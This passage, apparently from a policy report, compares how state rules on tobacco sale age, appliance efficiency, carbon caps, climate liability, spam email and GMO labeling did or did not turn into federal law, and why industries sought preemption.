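Researchers later compared high school students in Needham with those in surrounding communities, where the sale age was still 18. *Electronic Cigarettes and Youth in the United States* reports that the smoking rate fell by six percentage points in Needham and by three in the other communities. Including the neighboring communities makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison of Needham alone. But Needham is only one town, and a town that raises the age on its own may also differ in how strictly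 it inspects shops or how parents view smoking.

The idea spread slowly until 2015. By then about 30 localities, most of them in Massachusetts, had followed Needham. That year the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, estimated that with a national age of 21, a quarter fewer teenagers aged 15 to 17 would eventually start smoking. For people aged 18 to 20 it expected a drop of 15%. These projections gave legislators an authoritative figure to cite. Hawaii became the first state to adopt the higher age, and California followed in 2016. Six states had done so by February 2019. By that December the total was 19 states and more than 500 localities, according to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Tobacco 21 Laws to Reduce Underage Access*.

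Congress then raised the age nationwide in a spending law that President Trump signed on December 20, 2019. Only Congress could do this, because the 2009 act had barred the FDA from setting a minimum age above 18.

### Why Altria and Juul agreed

In December 2018 Altria bought 35% of Juul, the leading e-cigarette company, whose products had become very popular with teenagers. Altria wrote in its annual report for 2018 that it hoped to sell less harmful products to adult smokers, and that the rise in youth vaping "threatens this opportunity". It therefore supported a minimum sale age of 21 in both federal and state law. Juul also backed the change.

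A higher age also cost the companies little in the short run, since buyers aged 18 to 20 account for only a small share of cigarette sales, and it left every product on the market. Health groups suspected that the companies were supporting the age limit to head off bans on flavored products. They also complained that some industry-backed state bills combined the higher age with clauses that barred stricter local rules or punished young buyers instead of shops.

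The timing of events gives the critics some support. In September 2019 the Trump administration announced a plan to take most flavored e-cigarettes off the market. Three months later Congress raised the sale age to 21 without restricting flavors, and in January 2020 the FDA adopted a narrower policy that exempted menthol and disposable devices. This sequence does not show that the companies traded one measure for the other. Whatever their motives, the federal law set the age that advocates had sought since Needham.

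The companies did not get a federal ceiling either. Congress wrote the new age into the 2009 act but kept the clauses that let states and localities adopt stricter sales rules. Brookline, another Boston suburb, has since gone further by banning tobacco sales to anyone born in 2000 or later. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the ban in 2024.

Congress cannot order states to raise the sale age in their own laws because of the anti-commandeering rule, so it tied part of their federal funding for addiction services to keeping shops from selling tobacco to people under 21. A few states have kept a lower age in their statutes, which leaves the FDA to enforce the federal age there.

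### Why only one rule needed Congress

Manufacturers could apply the fire-safety rule nationwide on their own, because each company only had to change its cigarette paper, at modest cost, and the resulting cigarette was legal in every state. Once enough states had adopted the same test, the remaining legislatures were asking for something the companies had already agreed to do.

Manufacturers could not have spread the higher sale age in this way, because shops make the sales. A shop in a state with a limit of 18 had no reason to turn away a 19-year-old because of a law in California. Advocates needed a law in every state or an act of Congress, and 31 states had not passed one when the federal law passed. Some still have not, so relying only on states copying one another would probably have left gaps.

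The industry's position also differed between the two cases. Cigarette companies resisted a fire standard for decades, and Reynolds was still questioning New York's approach shortly before the rule took effect. The companies gave way after state laws had made it inconvenient to produce different cigarettes for different states. In 2019 the largest cigarette company was asking Congress to raise the sale age to 21, which made it easier for legislators from tobacco states to agree. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, the Senate majority leader, sponsored a bill to do so that May.

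Both rules have lasted. The sale age is set by a federal statute, which stayed in force when the presidency changed party in 2021 and 2025. The fire rule is not in federal statute, but undoing it nationally would take fifty separate state repeals, and manufacturers that have already switched to fire-safe cigarettes would gain little from seeking them.

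## State energy and climate policy: appliance standards that became federal, carbon limits that did not

Appliance makers, like cigarette makers, found it costly to build different products for different states, so in the 1980s they negotiated national efficiency standards, which still exist. States later tried to cap carbon emissions from power plants and industry, and then to make fossil-fuel companies pay for climate damage, but neither effort has produced a federal law.

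### The first refrigerator standards

State interest in appliance standards began before the oil crisis of 1973. A blackout in 1965 had made officials in the Northeast doubt that electricity demand could keep growing so fast, and Californians were arguing about where to put new power plants. In 1974 California created an Energy Commission that could set efficiency standards for appliances, and in 1976 the commission adopted its first limits for refrigerators. Nadel and Goldstein (1996), in *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards*, recall contentious hearings at which manufacturers opposed standards of any kind. Both worked for groups that campaigned for the standards, Goldstein for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that took a leading part in what followed.

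In 1975 Congress set voluntary targets for new appliances to use about 20% less energy. In 1978 it told the Department of Energy (DOE) to set binding standards. Manufacturers disliked the idea but used the debate to obtain federal preemption of state standards. They also won a clause requiring DOE to consider how any standard would affect manufacturers, and many of them expected this clause to prevent DOE from issuing standards at all.

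The Carter administration proposed standards in 1980 but left office before finishing them. The Reagan administration opposed standards on principle and asked Congress to repeal the program. When Congress refused, DOE delayed, and NRDC sued over the delay. DOE then decided in 1982 and 1983 that the main household appliances needed no standards, a decision that became known as the "no-standard standard". The law ruled out any standard that would not save a significant amount of energy. DOE predicted that the market would save a great deal of energy anyway, and found that the fairly weak standards it considered would add too little to those savings to be significant.

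NRDC, Minnesota and New York challenged DOE's decisions. The D.C. Circuit (1985) ruled in July that the decisions lacked substantial evidence and were in important respects contrary to law.

States had started to work on standards again by then. In the early 1980s several considered copying California's limits but found that this would save little energy, because California's rules had already changed what manufacturers sold elsewhere, a clear case of the California effect. These states could not afford the analysis needed for tighter standards, so they had to wait for California to act first. In 1983 NRDC asked the Energy Commission for new limits on refrigerators and central air conditioners, and after a year of hearings the commission adopted strict ones, to take effect in two stages. By 1986 Arizona, Florida, Kansas, Massachusetts and New York had all adopted standards for at least one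 product.

One manufacturer, Carrier, had already come to support California's new limits for air conditioners. In 1976 it had argued that market forces would make them more efficient, but it then found that its efficient models sold poorly in places without standards.

### The bargain of 1987

Appliance makers now faced a growing number of state standards, and a court had ordered DOE to write federal ones. They offered to negotiate with NRDC, and the two sides agreed on a bill by mid-1986. Congress passed it that fall, but President Reagan let it die without his signature. Congress passed it again early the next year by large majorities, and Reagan signed it in March 1987 as the National Appliance Energy Conservation Act.

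After the "no-standard standard", advocates had good reason to want numerical limits in a law that no energy secretary could reinterpret. They got efficiency limits written into the statute for products including refrigerators, washing machines, furnaces and water heaters. The act also set a schedule, running to 2007, on which DOE had to consider tighter limits, and it barred DOE from weakening a standard, a provision now known as the anti-backsliding rule.

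The federal program protects manufacturers from stricter state rules. A state may set its own efficiency standard for a covered product only if the Department of Energy (DOE) grants a waiver. To get one, the state must show "unusual and compelling State or local energy interests". DOE must refuse if the state's rule would significantly burden the manufacture, distribution, sale or servicing of the product nationwide.

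The waiver a state needs to set its own standard for a federally regulated appliance is much harder to obtain than the one California has for cars, because the burden of proof falls on the state instead of its opponents. California applied in 2005 for permission to limit the water used by washing machines. The Department of Energy refused, and a federal appeals court found the refusal unreasonable in 2009, but California never received the waiver.

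But states kept the power to regulate products that had no federal standard, and they used it to restart the process. Several states regulated ballasts, the devices that control the current in fluorescent lamps, and in 1988 Congress replaced their rules with a national standard at the same level. Massachusetts then ordered its energy office to regulate certain light bulbs, and its legislators proposed standards for electric motors. The prospect of more state rules led manufacturers and advocates to negotiate again, and the Energy Policy Act of 1992 set national standards for both products. Nadel and Goldstein estimate that the 1992 act roughly doubled the energy saved by the whole program.

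### What the standards saved

The average new refrigerator used 1,726 kilowatt-hours a year in 1972 and 653 in 1994, a fall of 62%. By then, manufacturers and advocates had jointly recommended another standard, which Nadel and Goldstein expected to lower the average to about 490. It took effect in 2001, three years later than proposed, because Congress froze new standards for a year in the mid-1990s.

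Rising electricity prices and utility rebates for efficient models also contributed to the efficiency gains of these years. But efficiency improved most around the dates when new standards took effect, and hardly at all in the years just after the standards of the early 1990s. If prices and rebates had been the main cause, the gains should have been steadier.

The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for stricter standards, estimates in its *External Power Supplies Proposed Rollback Comments* that all appliance standards together saved 6.0 quadrillion British thermal units in 2024, equal to 6.5% of the country's energy use.

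The effect on manufacturers is less clear. Nadel and Goldstein cite forecasts that a new standard slightly lowers manufacturers' returns at first and then raises them, because companies earn some profit on the more expensive parts. They also cite a 1995 review of 15 manufacturers' annual reports that found no mention of harm from standards. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026), using DOE estimates for lighting products, describes a tradeoff between lower energy bills for customers and reduced cash flow for manufacturers. Either way, buyers recover a higher purchase price through lower bills. One 1995 estimate put the benefits of the standards then in force at about three times their cost.

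### Has the bar on weakening held?

The anti-backsliding rule faced its first serious test in 2001. The Clinton administration, in its last days, had raised the minimum efficiency rating for central air conditioners from 10 to 13. The Bush administration delayed that standard and then replaced it with a rating of 12. In *NRDC v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the statute forbids DOE to weaken a published standard, even if manufacturers still have years to comply.

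The second Trump administration has gone much further. In May 2025 DOE announced 24 actions on efficiency standards, most of them proposals to loosen or remove limits. Opponents have also challenged the standards in Congress and the courts.

| Route | What happened | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Review Act | In 2025 Congress canceled new standards for tankless gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators. | The tighter limits have no effect. |
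| New DOE rules | DOE proposed to weaken or eliminate standards for 17 kinds of product. | Only two of the 24 actions announced in 2025 began as final rules. Both have taken effect and deregulated their products. |
| Furnace case | In June 2026 the Supreme Court told an appeals court to reconsider the 2023 standards for home furnaces and commercial water heaters. | The standards apply in the meantime. |
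| Stove case | In August 2026 an appeals court ruled for states that had challenged the 2024 standards for stoves. | DOE lost because it had adopted the standards without advance notice. |
| New legislation | In February 2026 the House voted 217–190 to let DOE repeal existing standards. | The bill had not become law by late August. |

The rule has therefore limited DOE more than anyone else. It does not bind Congress, which used the same fast procedure against these standards as against California's car waivers, and it does not stop a court from finding that a standard was unlawful from the start. An administration that cannot weaken a standard can also decline to defend it, and in the furnace case the government changed sides after the presidency changed party. *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* (Neustater, Welling and Mann, 2026) explains that the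 Solicitor General now agrees with the gas industry that DOE misread the statute when it effectively required a different kind of furnace.

In its stove ruling, the Fifth Circuit (2026) objected that DOE had used a "direct final rule", which skips the usual round of public comment. DOE uses this shortcut when manufacturers and advocates jointly recommend a standard, as they had for stoves. If other courts follow the Fifth Circuit, manufacturers and advocates will have less reason to negotiate joint recommendations.

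DOE argues that its own proposals do not violate the anti-backsliding rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025). The department says the rule protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, so DOE may undo any tightening it did itself. It also says the rule covers only products named in the statute and does not apply to some limits on water use.

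The argument about statutory levels is hard to reconcile with *Abraham*, where the court struck down the Bush administration's rating of 12 even though it was above the statutory 10. *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards*, published by Legal Planet in 2025, adds that the statute lets people petition to amend a standard only to make it stricter. DOE's argument about water is stronger. An appeals court has already found that Congress probably never gave DOE power over the water used by dishwashers and washing machines, and a standard that DOE had no power to set has a weak claim to protection.

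A rollback would also change what states may do. States could regulate a product again if DOE removed every federal standard for it, but they would still be preempted if DOE removed only the latest standard and left an older, weaker one in place. That weaker limit would then be the strictest anyone could enforce. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *States Can Avert Utility Bill Hikes from Federal Efficiency Standards Rollbacks* (2026) explains this and urges states to pass laws that would automatically adopt any federal standard DOE eliminates. New York, Vermont, Colorado and Hawaii passed such laws during the first Trump administration.

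Many manufacturers do not want a rollback, which they have warned would strand their investments and let in cheap, inefficient imports. Some do want a slower process for new standards. In July 2026 DOE proposed to require that any new standard save at least 10% of a product's energy use or 2 quadrillion British thermal units (Btu) over 30 years. In *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*, Walton (2026) reported that manufacturers welcomed a more predictable process but asked DOE not to apply it to standards it had already finalized. The Congressional Research Service tested a much lower threshold, 0.3 quadrillion Btu, on the 26 standards DOE issued from 2013 to 2017. That threshold would have blocked 14 of them, although those 14 accounted for only 8% of the energy saved.

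DOE has also proposed that its energy regulations expire unless it renews them. It withdrew a fast-track version in July 2026 after critics objected, but an identical proposal is still pending under the ordinary rulemaking process, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). None of the 21 sets of regulations on the initial expiry list contained appliance standards. A general clause in the proposal could still extend expiry to those standards, since the executive order behind it names the 1987 appliance act.

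### State caps on carbon

California's Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006 required the state to bring its greenhouse-gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2020. The Air Resources Board chose a mix of direct rules and a carbon market, which opened in 2013. The state caps total emissions and issues a matching number of permits, called allowances, each covering one metric ton. Companies must hand in an allowance for every ton they emit, and they can buy allowances from companies that have cut their emissions. The cap falls each year. Since 2015 it has also applied to suppliers of gasoline and natural gas, so it covers most of the state's emissions.

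Northeastern states started earlier but regulated fewer sources of emissions. Governor George Pataki of New York proposed a regional market in 2003, and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative began in 2009 with ten states. It caps only carbon dioxide from power plants. The states sell most of the allowances at auction and spend much of the money on energy efficiency. Pataki and Arnold Schwarzenegger, who signed California's law, were both Republicans.

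By 2009 six more western states and six midwestern ones were planning their own carbon markets. If all these plans had gone ahead, nearly half the states would have had carbon caps.

### The national cap that failed

On June 26, 2009, the House of Representatives voted 219–212 for a national cap on emissions. The bill is usually called Waxman–Markey, after its sponsors Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts. It aimed to cut emissions from covered sources to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050.

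In return, states would have stopped enforcing their own caps from 2012 through 2017, while a federal rule applied instead. Holders of California or northeastern allowances could have exchanged them for federal ones. States would have kept their other climate policies, such as requirements to buy renewable electricity, and could have brought back their caps in 2018. This moratorium would have restricted states far less than the 1987 appliance act did.

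Business was divided. Duke Energy, General Electric, DuPont and other large companies had joined environmental groups in calling for a national cap. The main association of electric utilities accepted the House bill after Waxman and Markey agreed to give utilities many of their allowances free. The American Petroleum Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce fought the bill, and several utilities left the Chamber in protest.

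The bill never reached a vote in the Senate. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the only Republican helping to write a Senate version, withdrew in April 2010. In May, John Kerry and Joseph Lieberman published a draft that would have ended state caps permanently, but this larger concession to industry did not win enough support. Several Democrats from states reliant on coal or heavy industry were also unwilling to vote for a cap. In July the majority leader, Harry Reid, announced that he did not have sixty votes.

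Most of the planned state markets then collapsed. The midwestern states never opened theirs, and by the end of 2011 every western state except California had left the regional plan. Many states had evidently expected their markets to lead quickly to a federal one and were reluctant to run them alone.

### What the states achieved alone

California met its 2020 target four years early, in 2016, when its emissions fell below the 1990 level of 431 million metric tons. In 2022 they were about 371 million tons, 14% below the 1990 level. The carbon market probably did not cause most of this decline. For several years allowances sold for little more than the state's minimum price, a sign that companies could meet the cap without much effort. Requirements for renewable electricity and cleaner cars probably contributed more.

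California's carbon market has at least lasted. Two oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, paid for much of a 2010 campaign to suspend the 2006 law behind it until unemployment fell, but about 62% of voters rejected the measure. Legislators have since extended the market twice, most recently to 2045. In 2019 the first Trump administration sued over the agreement linking it to Quebec's market, arguing among other things that California was conducting its own foreign policy. A federal judge rejected that argument in 2020.

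Carbon dioxide emissions from power plants in the northeastern states fell by roughly half between 2005 and 2020. They also fell steeply elsewhere in the country, mainly because cheap natural gas replaced coal. The economists Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff tried to separate these causes and estimated in 2015 that the region's emissions would have been about 24% higher without the program.

Higher emissions in other states offset part of that reduction. A cap raises the cost of running a coal or gas plant in New York but not in neighboring Pennsylvania, so power companies generate less in New York and import more. Economists call this leakage. Maniloff and Harrison Fell later found that the program had reduced coal power inside the region and increased gas-fired power in Pennsylvania and Ohio, and that the increase canceled about half of the cut in emissions. Total emissions still fell because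 the gas plants were cleaner than the coal plants they replaced.

California tried to prevent leakage by making companies surrender allowances for imported electricity too. But a supplier can send its existing hydropower to California and sell its coal power to another state, which lowers the emissions counted for California without changing what fuel is burned. Companies can also sell their stakes in coal plants. In 2013 Southern California Edison sold its share of two generating units at the Four Corners coal plant in New Mexico to an Arizona utility, and the units kept running.

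Leakage would shrink if more states joined, but membership has depended on which party holds the governor's office. New Jersey left the northeastern program under a Republican governor at the end of 2011 and returned under a Democrat in 2020. Virginia joined under a Democrat in 2021 and left under a Republican at the end of 2023. Pennsylvania, whose power plants gain most from leakage, tried to join in 2022, but its courts blocked the plan and the state abandoned it in a 2025 budget deal.

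### Charging companies for climate damage

After Congress rejected a carbon cap, some states and cities took action against fossil fuel producers. Many sued, modeling their cases on the state tobacco suits of the 1990s. Vermont and New York passed laws targeting these companies.

Vermont and New York borrowed from Superfund, the 1980 federal law that makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste whether or not they were careless. Vermont's law, passed in May 2024, applies to companies whose fuels have caused more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse-gas emissions since 1995. The state is to calculate what climate change has cost it and charge each company a share. New York passed a similar law that December but fixed the total in advance, at $75 billion over 25 years. The companies would have started paying a combined total of about $3 billion a year in 2028 (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund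 Ruling Tests State Laws*).

On April 8, 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to act against state laws that burden domestic energy. The order singled out the laws in New York and Vermont and also criticized California's carbon market. Like the later order on state AI laws, it relied on the Justice Department to win in court. The department sued New York and Vermont within a month. It also sued Hawaii and Michigan, which were preparing to sue oil companies, but both states filed their suits anyway.

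Two judges have ruled against New York's climate superfund law. On August 31, 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for a group of Republican-led states and trade associations. On September 23, Judge Kevin Castel ruled for the Justice Department in a separate suit and permanently blocked enforcement, as Jones (2026) reported in *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*. Both judges held that the Clean Air Act and the federal government's power over foreign affairs preempt the law. Neither ruling came from an appeals court, and Drugmand (2026), in *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*, noted after the August decision that the fight might not be over. The first ruling could still make other states hesitate to pass similar laws. Connecticut is among the states considering one, according to Brown (2026), in *Judge blocks NY 'climate Superfund' law in closely watched case*. The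 suit against Vermont was still pending when the Justice Department announced the August decision.

New York's best argument is that its law charges companies for past emissions without limiting new ones. A company that pays may go on producing as much oil as it likes. But courts often treat liability as a kind of regulation, as the Supreme Court did in the *Cipollone* tobacco case. The two states also faced unfavorable precedent, because an appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in both New York and Vermont had rejected a similar suit by New York City in 2021.

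The federal position also has a weakness. In February 2026 EPA concluded that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles, while the Justice Department argues that the same act bars states from charging for greenhouse gases. Both claims could be true, since Congress can displace state law without using all its own power. But preemption is harder to infer from a statute when the agency in charge keeps narrowing its reading of what the statute covers.

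### The Boulder case

The U.S. Supreme Court may soon settle much of this. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor in state court, seeking money for the local costs of climate change. The plaintiffs claim the companies sold fossil fuels while hiding what they knew about the danger. The Colorado Supreme Court let the suit proceed in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court.

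The Supreme Court heard the Boulder climate case on October 5, 2026. The Trump administration urged the justices to end the suit (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, counts more than two dozen similar claims that could depend on the outcome. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, saw no clear sign in the argument of how the Court would rule.

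The companies say that Boulder is asking a Colorado jury to set policy for emissions from the whole world, which only federal law can do. They can point to a 1987 water pollution case in which the Supreme Court held that people harmed by pollution from another state may sue under the law of that state, but not under the law of their own. Greenhouse gases come from everywhere, so applying that rule would leave Boulder with almost no claim. Boulder replies that it is suing over how two companies sold and described a product, which states have always policed, and that the Clean Air Act does not mention such suits.

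A broad ruling for the companies would probably invalidate the New York and Vermont laws too. A ruling for Boulder would help those states less, because their laws charge companies for emissions without requiring proof of deception.

Some Republicans want Congress to end the lawsuits regardless of how the Court rules. In June 2025 sixteen Republican attorneys general suggested a liability shield like the one Congress gave gun manufacturers in 2005, which blocks most suits over crimes committed with their products. Representative Harriet Hageman of Wyoming and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas took up the idea in 2026 with bills to block both the lawsuits and the state laws. Such a bill would normally need sixty votes in the Senate.

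### Why only the appliance standards became federal

A state appliance standard imposes costs on manufacturers wherever they are. A refrigerator maker in Iowa had to follow California's rules or stop selling there, and each new state standard forced the same choice in another market. A state carbon cap, by contrast, can benefit companies elsewhere. New York's cap cost Pennsylvania power companies nothing and even brought them customers, so they had no reason to ask Congress for one national rule. The states that most needed a federal cap, to stop emissions from shifting to uncapped states, could put little pressure on the companies and states that benefited from that shift.

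The costs also fell on different people. Someone who buys an efficient refrigerator pays a little more and gets the money back through lower bills. A carbon cap raises the price of electricity and fuel for everyone, most of all in places that depend on coal, while the benefits are spread across the world and arrive decades later. Supporters of the 2009 bill tried to reduce these costs by giving away allowances, but 44 House Democrats still voted against it.

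Appliance makers could also negotiate as a group. They sold similar products, disliked the same patchwork of state standards and needed only one agreement with NRDC and its allies. The companies affected by a carbon cap had conflicting interests. A utility with many nuclear plants would profit from a price on carbon, whereas a coal company might not survive one. The oil industry is largely united in the liability cases, but it wants immunity rather than a uniform national charge. The two sides in those cases have very little to trade, because an oil company cannot undo emissions from fuel it sold twenty years ago, whereas an appliance maker could redesign a refrigerator to meet a standard.

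Partisanship has grown over the same period. Republicans helped pass the 1987 act over Reagan's initial objections, but only eight House Republicans voted for the 2009 cap. Even appliance standards now divide the parties. All 210 Republicans who voted on the House bill of February 2026 supported it, along with only seven Democrats, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for LEGISLATIVE DAY OF FEBRUARY 24, 2026* (2026). Congress probably would not pass the 1987 act today, but opponents of the act need a new statute to undo it.

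These explanations overlap, and three cases cannot show how much each one matters. The acid rain program suggests that Congress can pass a cap on power plant emissions. In 1990, large majorities of both parties voted to create a national market for sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Like a carbon cap, the sulfur dioxide cap fell hardest on coal states. But it was much cheaper, since power companies could switch to low-sulfur coal or clean their exhaust. A Republican president had also proposed it.

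## Spam and genetically modified food: state laws answered by weaker federal ones

Appliance makers escaped state standards by accepting strict national ones, but email marketers in 2003 and food manufacturers in 2016 gave up much less. In both the email and food cases, one state had passed a law that the industry badly wanted to avoid, and Congress replaced it with a milder one within weeks of its effective date.

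### California's ban on unsolicited email

Spam, or unsolicited commercial email, grew from 8% of all email in January 2001 to 65% in July 2004, according to a filtering company's figures cited in the Congressional Research Service report *Spam* (Smith, 2006). By the fall of 2003, about 37 states had laws against it. Many of these laws banned deceptive messages or made senders identify their advertisements. California, for instance, required the label "ADV:" in the heading. Labeling was a common way for marketers to comply with state laws, according to *Spam Gets Canned* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2003).

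In 2003 California went beyond labeling and required senders of spam to have recipients' consent. The legislature started with two bills. One, by Senator Debra Bowen, required consent and failed in committee. ClickZ's *A Tale of Two Anti-Spam Bills* reported that the other, by Senator Kevin Murray, passed its committee 13–0 with support from Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, and that consumer groups considered it the weaker bill. But by the time Murray's bill, *SB 186* (California Legislature, 2003), passed the Senate 29–8 and the Assembly 71–7, it required consent too. The governor signed it on September 23, 2003, and it was due to take effect on January 1, 2004.

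The federal CAN-SPAM Act took effect on the same day, so California could never enforce its consent rule. The table compares *California Business and Professions Code Sections 17529-17529.9* (2005) with the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*.

| | California | CAN-SPAM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | An advertiser needs the recipient's consent first. Customers and people who have made an inquiry are exceptions. | An advertiser may write to anyone who has not objected. |
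| Opting out | Customers must be able to unsubscribe. | Every recipient must be able to unsubscribe, and the sender has ten business days to stop. |
| Who may sue | Recipients, email providers and the state attorney general | Federal agencies, state officials and internet providers |
| Damages per message | $1,000, up to $1 million for each mailing | Up to $250 in a state's suit, and up to $100 or $25 in a provider's |
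| Deception | No false sender information or misleading subject lines | The same, with up to five years in prison for the worst offenses |

Individuals lost the right to sue, an issue that has also divided Congress over privacy bills. State officials can still sue under the federal act, but they must notify the FTC and cannot sue a company while the FTC is suing it for the same violation. The federal act was stricter in a few respects, such as requiring a postal address in every advertisement.

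### Twelve weeks in Congress

The Direct Marketing Association, a trade group, had long argued that marketers should police themselves. In October 2002 it conceded that this was not working and announced that it would seek legislation. After California acted, the association also wanted protection from the state's law. In October 2003 it said it was working for a federal law that would "preempt state law, including SB 186", in a statement quoted in beSpacific's *Marketing Association Seeks To Preempt CA Privacy Law*.

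Marketers could not easily limit their compliance to California, because the law applied to any address that a Californian used and an email address does not show where its owner lives. NetCreations, which managed mailing lists, began deleting every address that it could link to California or whose state it did not know. Its president, Michael Mayor, told ClickZ that the law would make the whole business illegal if the company were based in California, as *Marketers to Ask Feds to Quash California Anti-Spam Law* reported. People on the company's lists had agreed to hear from "partners", not from each advertiser by name.

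The Senate passed its bill 97–0 on October 22, and the House passed an amended version 392–5 a month later. A committee of state attorneys general objected that the bill had too many loopholes and required too much proof. President Bush signed it on December 16, twelve weeks after California's governor signed SB 186. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes* attributes the act's strong industry support to its preemption of the state laws.

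### What the exception for deception left to states

CAN-SPAM displaces any state law that expressly regulates commercial email, except to the extent that the law prohibits "falsity or deception" in a message. It also leaves general state laws in place, such as those on contracts and trespass. The exception for falsity or deception could have left states a great deal of power, because the FTC found signs of falsity in 66% of the 1,000 pieces of spam it examined in 2003.

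Federal appeals courts narrowed the exception for state laws against deception. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (Fourth Circuit, 2006), the recipient of eleven cruise advertisements sued under an Oklahoma law. The messages gave a return address that did not work and wrongly stated that the recipient had signed up for them, but they named the company and explained how to reach it. The court held that Congress had preserved state laws against real deception, not laws that punish immaterial mistakes. Otherwise, it reasoned, a company could again face different state rules for the same harmless error. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), where the plaintiff complained that the "from" lines did not clearly identify the sender.

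States cannot require consent for an honest advertisement, but they can still go further than the federal act when a message misleads people. In 2011 a California appeals court let recipients use the state's ban on deceptive email without proving every element of fraud, such as that they had relied on the message. In 2025 Washington State's highest court held that a similar law covers any false or misleading subject line, in a case about Old Navy emails that allegedly misstated when sales would end. Recipients in some states can therefore sue over deceptive email, which CAN-SPAM does not let them do.

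The federal act did not produce a clear fall in spam. One email-filtering company measured spam at 77% of its traffic in 2004 and 68% in 2005, but another reported 81% in January 2006. Their methods differed, so the figures are not comparable. A software company estimated that nearly two-thirds of spam came from outside the United States by April 2005. California would have had difficulty enforcing its law against those senders too, although the law also applied to the companies whose products they advertised.

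### Vermont's labels

In May 2014 Vermont became the first state to require labels on genetically modified food without waiting for other states to act. The rule covered packaged food sold in Vermont from July 1, 2016, wherever it was made. IDFA (2014), a dairy industry group, reported an estimate that 80% of the food sold in the country was at least partly produced with genetic engineering. Legislators expected a lawsuit and set aside $1.5 million to fight it.

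Connecticut and Maine had already passed labeling laws, but these would take effect only if enough other states passed similar ones. Connecticut required four other states, including one of its neighbors, and the northeastern states among them had to have a combined population of at least 20 million. Maine required a group of five adjoining states that included New Hampshire, its only neighboring state. These conditions kept small states from facing the industry alone, but they meant that Vermont could not trigger either law by itself. Still, about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending, and Fu and Phillips-Robins think the prospect of more state laws worried food companies more than Vermont's law did.

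Supporters of labels lacked good evidence that modified food was harmful. The FDA required no label because it saw no material difference between most modified foods and ordinary ones. In May 2016 the National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on the market were riskier to eat. Supporters replied that people may have other reasons to want to know how their food is produced, such as concern about herbicides. Manufacturers feared that shoppers would read the label as a warning.

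The Grocery Manufacturers Association called the law "critically flawed" and warned that each state might adopt different rules, according to *Vermont passes bill requiring GMO labeling* (Gerrard, 2014). The association sued, but a federal judge declined to block the law in 2015. In early 2016 Campbell Soup, General Mills, Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra announced that they would label their products nationwide. General Mills explained that labeling food for only one state would significantly raise its costs. This was a California effect without a large market, since Vermont has about one in 500 of the country's people.

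### A federal rule with a QR code

In July 2015 the House voted 275–150 to ban state labeling requirements and leave labels voluntary. A similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016, with only 48 of the 60 votes it needed. Senators Pat Roberts and Debbie Stabenow then worked out a compromise that required disclosure but let manufacturers provide it through a QR code that shoppers scan with a phone. President Obama signed the bill on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

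The ban on different state labels applied immediately, but the federal replacement took years. The Agricultural Marketing Service's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018) records that the agency, part of the Department of Agriculture, received more than 112,000 responses to its first questions. The agency issued the standard in December 2018, but compliance did not become fully mandatory until January 2022, so for almost five and a half years no government in the United States required a label on these foods.

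| | Vermont's law | Federal standard as issued in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information appears | In words on the package | In words, in a symbol, behind a QR code or by text message |
| Term | "Produced with genetic engineering" | "Bioengineered" |
| Highly refined ingredients, such as corn oil | Label required | No disclosure if tests cannot detect modified genetic material |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product | Audits of company records, but no fines or recalls |

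Retailers and campaign groups sued in 2020. Before issuing the standard, the department had concluded from a study that QR codes would not give shoppers adequate access to the information. It kept them because Congress had listed them as an option, and added text messages as another. In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (Collins, 2025), the Ninth Circuit told the trial court to strike down the QR code and text-message rules. It also found that the department was wrong to treat undetectable genetic material as absent. However, it let the department keep the word "bioengineered", which the plaintiffs considered unfamiliar to shoppers.

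On August 3, 2026, a judge ordered the department to rewrite the standard before 2028 and refused its request for another year. *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that the decision affects products such as chips and sodas made with refined corn oil or sugar. Some exemption could return, because the act separately lets the department decide how much modified material a food must contain before the company has to disclose it.

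### Why both industries won quickly

California and Vermont each set a date after which companies would have to change their business or risk penalties. These deadlines gave companies a reason to want a federal law soon and Congress a reason to stop postponing one. But a deadline does not guarantee a quick result. Vermont gave the food industry more than two years' notice, and Congress still missed the date because senators disagreed about voluntary labels.

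Each industry was united in wanting uniform national rules. Campbell broke with other food manufacturers by supporting compulsory labels, but it too wanted them to be the same everywhere. Marketers wanted one federal rule on spam, and internet providers, whose networks bore much of the cost of spam, got a right to sue under it.

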